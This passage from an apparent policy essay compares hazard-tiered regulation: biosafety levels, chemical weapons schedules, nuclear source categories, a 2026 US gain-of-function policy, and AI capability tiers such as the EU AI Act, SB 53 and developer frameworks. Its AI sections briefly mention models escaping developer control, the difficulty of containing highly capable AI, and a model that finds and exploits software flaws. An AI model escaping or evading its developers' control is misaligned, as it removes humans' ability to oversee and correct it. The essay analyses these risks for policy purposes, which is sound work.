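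Nielsen doesn't describe a design, and it isn't clear how one could have the advantages of both monopoly and competition. He says that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which is part of its appeal for preventing catastrophes, but he also lists the lack of competition among the causes of past abuse.

Safeguards also make a system less reliable. Suppose five independent bodies must each approve an interception, and each responds in time in 99 per cent of genuine cases. All five would respond in time in only 95 per cent of cases. Such a system would still prevent about 1.25 billion of the 1.3 billion deaths from city bombs in the earlier example. But if 8,200 people were trying to release a pathogen, about 400 would succeed.

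## How do rules scaled to the size of the hazard work, and where do they fail?

Regulators scale rules to the hazard by sorting hazards into classes, attaching safeguards to each class, and moving a hazard to another class when they learn more about it. A school that teaches with harmless bacteria needs a sink and sensible habits, while a laboratory that grows Ebola needs sealed suits with their own air supply. Most of the burden falls on the few people who handle the most dangerous things. This is why screening laboratory staff in the earlier example was much better value than putting a tag on everybody.

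Rules scaled to the size of the hazard suit the view that harm comes in degrees. They still need lines, but they use several, so misplacing one is usually a less serious mistake than misplacing a single line between gray and black.

### Biosafety levels and the select agent rules

American laboratories follow a manual from two federal health agencies, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which first appeared in 1984. It sets out four levels of containment:

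| Level | Typical organism | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, no food, work on an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, filtered cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, all work with the organism in cabinets |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, a separate zone, a shower on the way out |

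The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. Staff can prepare a patient's sputum for a tuberculosis test at level 2, but they need level 3 to grow the bacteria, because a culture contains far more of them. If a new organism is closely related to one that needs level 4, laboratories must handle it at level 4 until they have enough data to confirm or lower the level.

Starting at the stricter level makes sense when q × r × H is greater than the extra cost, C. Here q is the chance that the organism is dangerous, r is how much the stricter level cuts the chance of a release, and H is the harm a release would do. If q is 5 per cent, r is one in 1,000 and H is $10 billion, the stricter level is worth up to $500,000 for that project. If later tests show that q is only 0.1 per cent, it is worth up to $10,000, and the laboratory should probably move the work down a level.

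Biosafety levels mainly prevent accidents, while another set of rules deals with theft and misuse. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of certain dangerous organisms and toxins, called "select agents". After the anthrax letters of 2001, it extended the rules to anyone who possesses or uses these agents.

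The list now has more than 60 entries, and the government must review it at least every two years. Laboratories must register, and their staff need an FBI background check before getting access. For the most dangerous entries, known as Tier 1, employers must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep watching for signs of trouble.

### The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 member countries, sorts chemicals by their military danger and their peaceful uses. Its classes are called schedules:

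| Schedule | Example | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin | One tonne in total per country, only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against attack |
| 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and also to make mustard gas | Plants declare it above 1 tonne a year, and inspectors may visit above 10 |
| 3: large peaceful uses | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Plants declare it above 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit above 200 |

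The limits for a few Schedule 2 chemicals are much lower. Countries also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

The schedules determine what inspectors look at, but the treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon, scheduled or not, unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose. Chlorine isn't on any schedule because the world needs so much of it to treat water. The treaty's inspectorate still concluded that the Syrian air force had used a chemical weapon when it dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018.

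This general definition covers poisons that nobody has listed yet. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet nerve agents that weren't then on the schedules. The treaty already made the attack illegal. The member countries' decision to add the Novichoks to Schedule 1 took effect in June 2020, more than two decades after a Soviet chemist had made their existence public.

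Reclassification can also relax a rule. Saxitoxin, a poison found in shellfish, is on Schedule 1, so countries had to give 30 days' notice before sending it abroad. Laboratories needed tiny amounts to test seafood and diagnose poisoning, and in 1999 the members dropped the waiting period for medical shipments of 5 milligrams or less.

### The graded approach to nuclear safety

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks countries to spend effort on safety in proportion to the radiation risk. For radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals and factories, it does this with a ratio. Let A be the activity of a source and D the activity at which that substance could kill or permanently injure someone if nobody controlled it. The category depends on A/D:

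| Category | A/D | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Machines that sterilize medical equipment |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Industrial radiography |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Some industrial gauges |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Weaker gauges |
| 5 | Below 0.01 | Small medical implants |

For caesium-137, D is 0.1 terabecquerels. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open a caesium source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic. Its activity was about 51 terabecquerels, roughly 500 times D. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. That ratio alone would put the source in Category 2, but the IAEA now places radiotherapy machines of this type in Category 1 by default, because it also considers how people use a source.

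Engineers similarly rank each part of a nuclear plant by what would happen if it failed, so an emergency cooling pump has to meet far stricter standards than the office heating. They also rank possible accidents by how often they expect them. A plant must get through fairly common faults without damage, and its safety systems must contain the rare accidents it was designed to withstand.

The nuclear system comes closest of the three to measuring harm on a continuous scale, since A/D can take any value. But it still sorts those values into five categories so that inspectors know which rules to apply.

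### From lists to outcomes in pathogen research

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make an organism more harmful. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaces rules from 2024 and changes classification from "list-based" to "risk-based".

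The new policy covers every biological agent, not just a list of the worst. It names seven outcomes, including making an agent spread more easily, defeating a vaccine, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct one. Research falls into one of two classes:

- Federal agencies may not fund work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the outcomes and could do significant harm to society.
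- They may fund work that could potentially lead to such an outcome, but only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure that it does not belong in the first class.

The policy sets a much lower threshold for harm than those used for global catastrophes. A surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system is enough. Researchers must classify their own work before applying for funding. If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be in the banned class, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution or researcher who fails to recognize and report this can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

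Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the change because no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do. Others think the wording is too vague to follow. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules but thinks the policy could turn out to be either too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

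These critics have a point about the incentives. A researcher who wrongly labels safe work as risky faces delay, while one who wrongly labels risky work as safe may lose five years of funding. Cautious researchers will either send too much to the reviewers or avoid the subject. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports worries that the restrictions will leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. Whether that happens depends on how agencies interpret "substantial risk", which the policy doesn't define. The policy does say that research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would give it a non-trivial likelihood.

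The chemical treaty offers one way to combine the two methods. It uses a general definition to decide what is forbidden and a list to decide what inspectors check, so a factory manager knows in advance which forms to fill in. The American policy keeps the select agent list, but that list covers possession of the organisms, and researchers have no comparable list of experiments.

### Tiers for artificial intelligence

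AI rules classify systems in different ways, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does so mostly by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. It classifies as high-risk any AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and requires risk management, records and human oversight for these systems. Chatbots mostly have to disclose that they are machines, and most other uses carry few duties. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

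General-purpose models have no single use, so the Act sets separate duties for their developers, which began to apply in August 2025. All developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for openly released models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption with the European Commission.

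California's 2025 law SB 53 combines a threshold for computing power with a measure of harm. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for handling "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control.

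The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Bostrom's threshold of 1.23 billion deaths is about 25 million times California's. The gap is reasonable, because a duty to publish a safety plan is a much smaller burden on society than the Panopticon would be. But because California's definition of a catastrophe requires a "single incident", it would not cover a thousand separate AI-assisted attacks that killed 40 people each.

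AI developers classify their models by capability. In 2023 Anthropic based its first safety levels on the biosafety levels. In May 2025 it applied its third level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Laboratories take the same precaution with a new relative of a level 4 organism.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, described early evidence that the company's unreleased model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later,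 after more tests, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI may still release a model it rates Critical. In November it released a more specialized model to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers had used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers, including 588 that nobody had known about. OpenAI also told Linux's maintainers about 304 critical flaws and proposed patches. The same day, it opened an older model with a High rating to all customers in its programme for authorized security testing. So OpenAI gives fewer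 people access to more dangerous models, much as biologists restrict who can enter a level 4 laboratory.

Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has also applied tiers to the stages of development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by its own staff, and public release), and a model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. During research, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it trains the model without live internet access.

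In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrict their models, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Tabarrok and Nielsen make the same argument about the urn, that the colour of a ball depends partly on the people who draw it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but thinks that even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what more capable systems would need.

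That disagreement matters for any system of tiers, because the top class only helps if adequate safeguards exist. Virologists know how to contain Ebola, but nobody has yet shown how to contain an AI system much more capable than its developers. If no safeguard is good enough, the only safe rule for the top class is not to build the technology. OpenAI seems to accept this. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that in November 2026 the company said it would rather give up superintelligent AI than risk losing control of it.

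### Classifying before the harm is known

Tiered rules protect people only if somebody puts each hazard in the right tier. In 2015 the US army discovered that its laboratory at Dugway in Utah had spent about a decade sending live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories in samples it believed were dead. Dead samples need little containment, so many of the recipients handled the samples without the strict precautions that live anthrax requires.

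Sometimes nobody can know the right hazard class before an experiment is done. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had altered a mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile, and had produced a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so it seemed a safe virus to work on. Under the new American policy, a federally funded team would have to stop and report such a result within a day. The rule might keep the strain from spreading, but it wouldn't prevent the discovery.

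The third step, reclassifying as evidence comes in, can also fail. The Fukushima nuclear plant had defences designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its operator, TEPCO, calculated that waves could reach 15.7 metres, but it asked for further study of the method and did not build a higher wall. The tsunami of March 2011 was about 14 metres high. TEPCO did much of the classifying itself, and reclassifying the hazard would have cost it a great deal of money.

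AI developers have the same conflict of interest, since they run most of the tests that determine their own models' tiers. OpenAI moved Astra to a higher tier at a commercial cost, which shows that self-classification can work, but not how often developers decide that doubtful evidence isn't enough to move a model up.

AI also makes timing more important. A developer can restrict a model overnight if it runs only on the developer's own computers. Once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy, and moving the model to a stricter class later has little effect. This is Bostrom's point that nobody can put a ball back in the urn. Such models have to be classified correctly before release.

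### Cliff edges

Any threshold between classes gives people a reason to stay just below it. A developer who plans a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations can avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk by cutting the run by a tenth, which would hardly make the model less dangerous. Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations by outside estimates. That is below both the European and Californian thresholds, although the model performed close to the best of the time.

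A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as models need less computation to reach the same ability. If that computation fell tenfold every two years, an ability that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in two years. Unless California lowered its threshold, its law would stop covering models as capable as the ones it was written for. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill in 2024, he similarly argued that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

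Measuring capability directly would be better, but tests take time and people can disagree about the results. A count of calculations is available before training starts, so regulators can use it to choose which models to test, then use the test results to decide the safeguards. The EU comes close to this by letting developers contest the presumption.

A rule can also avoid most cutoffs by using weights instead of classes. The Montreal Protocol weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one tonne, a tonne of the fire-extinguishing gas halon-1301 as ten tonnes, and a tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22 as 55 kilograms. Countries have to keep the weighted total for each group of gases under a limit, so every tonne they avoid helps and nobody gains much by stopping just below a threshold. Weights work for ozone because the harm adds up, but they don't help with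 a pathogen, since the first release may do all the damage.

### Laxer countries and competition

Bostrom points out two weaknesses in the American system for controlling pathogens. No global body coordinates such rules, so dangerous people could look for a country with looser ones. The rules also mostly control physical samples, while information and technology are increasingly important. In 2018, for example, Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt the horsepox virus, which no longer seemed to exist in nature, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by mail for about $100,000. Horsepox is harmless to people, but it is related to smallpox, which officially exists in only two guarded laboratories. The American policy of 2026 still allows purely computational work on new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a threat.

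Tighter rules at home can make matters worse if enough work moves. Suppose that a country's laboratories have one accident a year between them, that stricter rules would halve this, and that laboratories in a laxer country are ten times as accident-prone as the first country's are now. If a share m of the work moves abroad, the expected number of accidents becomes

0.5 × (1 − m) + 10 × m

This is more than 1 if m is above about 5 per cent, so the stricter rules backfire if they drive away more than about one project in 20. The American policy is meant to prevent this for government-funded work by banning funds for research in "countries of concern" and checking the oversight in other countries. It doesn't cover private money, and according to a footnote, a wider ban would need new legislation.

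AI developers face this pressure from rival companies as well as from other countries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If that applied to all its work, a rival with the same computers and no monitoring could do in five months what took OpenAI six. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that this won't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

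Anthropic has loosened its policy too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, goes through complaints by Nathan Calvin, who works for an AI policy group. One is that the third version of the policy, from February 2026, abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about a risk. In reply, Amodei lists costly steps in the other direction, including delaying the Mythos model and aggressively filtering biological questions.

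Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Thresholds have to change as evidence comes in, so a change alone isn't a sign of bad faith. But outsiders will find it hard to tell a correction from a concession when the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and sells the model.

The three older systems are better protected against this. A chemical company can't rewrite the schedules, and its competitors in nearly every country face the same ones. In November, OpenAI proposed something similar: all leading developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new threshold, so that careful companies don't lose out. The first test would be whether people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. No government has adopted the proposal so far.

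### Bostrom's partial measures

Bostrom accepts that restricting access to materials, tools and infrastructure is a very good way to deal with some gray-ball threats. For biotechnology he suggests several measures of this kind:

- Suppliers would have to check who their customers are, and governments would track important materials and equipment.
- Certain laboratories would screen their staff and monitor them at work.
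- A few closely watched companies would make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine.
- Amateur biologists would need a licence.
- Funders would ask whether a result could make an attack easier for less skilled people, as well as whether the experiment itself was safe.

He also wants better protection for whistleblowers, a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, and more work on detecting outbreaks and filtering air. These measures are much closer to the biosafety levels than to the High-tech Panopticon, and he thinks it might be prudent to start with them. He adds that they would protect against only some scenarios, perhaps only for a time.

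How much these rules could achieve depends on how many people have the means to attack. In the earlier example of a million trained people, one of whom on average wanted to release a deadly pathogen, police who stopped 90 per cent of attempts still left a 10 per cent chance of a release. If licences and supplier checks instead cut the number of people with the means to 10,000, the chance would be 1 per cent. Screening that caught nine out of ten of the dangerous people would then reduce it to 0.1 per cent. While the means are scarce, controlling access is far more effective than catching attackers, and it places no restrictions on nearly everyone.

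That advantage disappears as the ability to make the pathogen spreads. If ten million people could make it in an ordinary kitchen, about ten of them would want to, and no laboratory rule would reach them. Access limits therefore delay the danger, and they help most if people use that time to develop vaccines and better detection.

Bostrom also mentions graded versions of surveillance. In one footnote, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tags, and in another, people under weak suspicion would only lose access to dangerous materials. Suppose there were 8,200 attackers and the list contained 100 innocent people for each of them. The list would have about 830,000 names, one in 10,000 of the world's population, and tagging them at $140 each would cost about $116 million a year, instead of $1.15 trillion for tagging everyone.

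The list would have to include almost every attacker, however. If it missed one in ten, it would do no better than police who stop 90 per cent of attacks. That success rate is a great help against city bombs but not against a pathogen that kills billions. The list would also put the whole burden on 820,000 innocent people, whom the authorities would have to choose before anybody had done anything.

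### Which vulnerabilities tiers could contain

| Vulnerability | Could tiers contain it? | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type-1 with scarce ingredients or skills | Largely, for a time | Few people have access, and every capable country takes part |
| Type-1 with ingredients everywhere (easy nukes) | No | |
| Type-2a (safe first strike) | Partly | Rival states accept inspection |
| Type-2b (worse global warming) | Yes, if they are strong enough | Most large emitters take part |
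| Type-0 (surprising strangelets) | Rarely | Somebody suspects the danger in advance |

Scaled rules work best for Type-2b vulnerabilities, where each person does a little damage and a rule can charge or limit them in proportion to it. But countries have to agree on the rule, which Bostrom thinks may require global governance. Countries agreed to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol without a world government, though substitutes for fossil fuels have been harder to adopt than those for CFCs.

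The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partly encouraging precedent for Type-2a. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed all of them by 2023. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and North Korea never joined. The great powers also lost little by giving these weapons up, because they had proved of limited use against armies with protective equipment. In a "safe first strike" world, each side would believe that its survival could depend on keeping its weapons, and that a rival who cheated could destroy it. A schedule of forbidden weapons might help in calm times, but states would probably not keep to it in a crisis.

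For Type-0 vulnerabilities, regulators could sort experiments by how far they go beyond anything that happens in nature and demand more analysis for the strangest. Physicists did this informally for particle colliders when they pointed out that cosmic rays have hit the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it. An experiment with no natural counterpart would belong in the highest class. This system would catch dangers that somebody thinks to ask about, but an error like the one before Castle Bravo could still put an experiment in the wrong class.

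Whether tiered rules work against a type-1 vulnerability depends most on its ingredients. They work well against a nuclear bomb that needs plutonium, and they would help somewhat against a pathogen that needs a skilled team and DNA made to order. They could do nothing about a bomb made from glass, metal and batteries. A government could put sheet glass in its highest class, but it would then have to control every window in the world, and the rule would no longer be scaled to the hazard. AI might make tiers ineffective against some technologies by giving ordinary people skills that only specialists have now. The safeguards would then have to apply to the AI systems themselves. A few companies still control access to the most capable models, but that control lasts only as long as nobody publishes equally capable ones.
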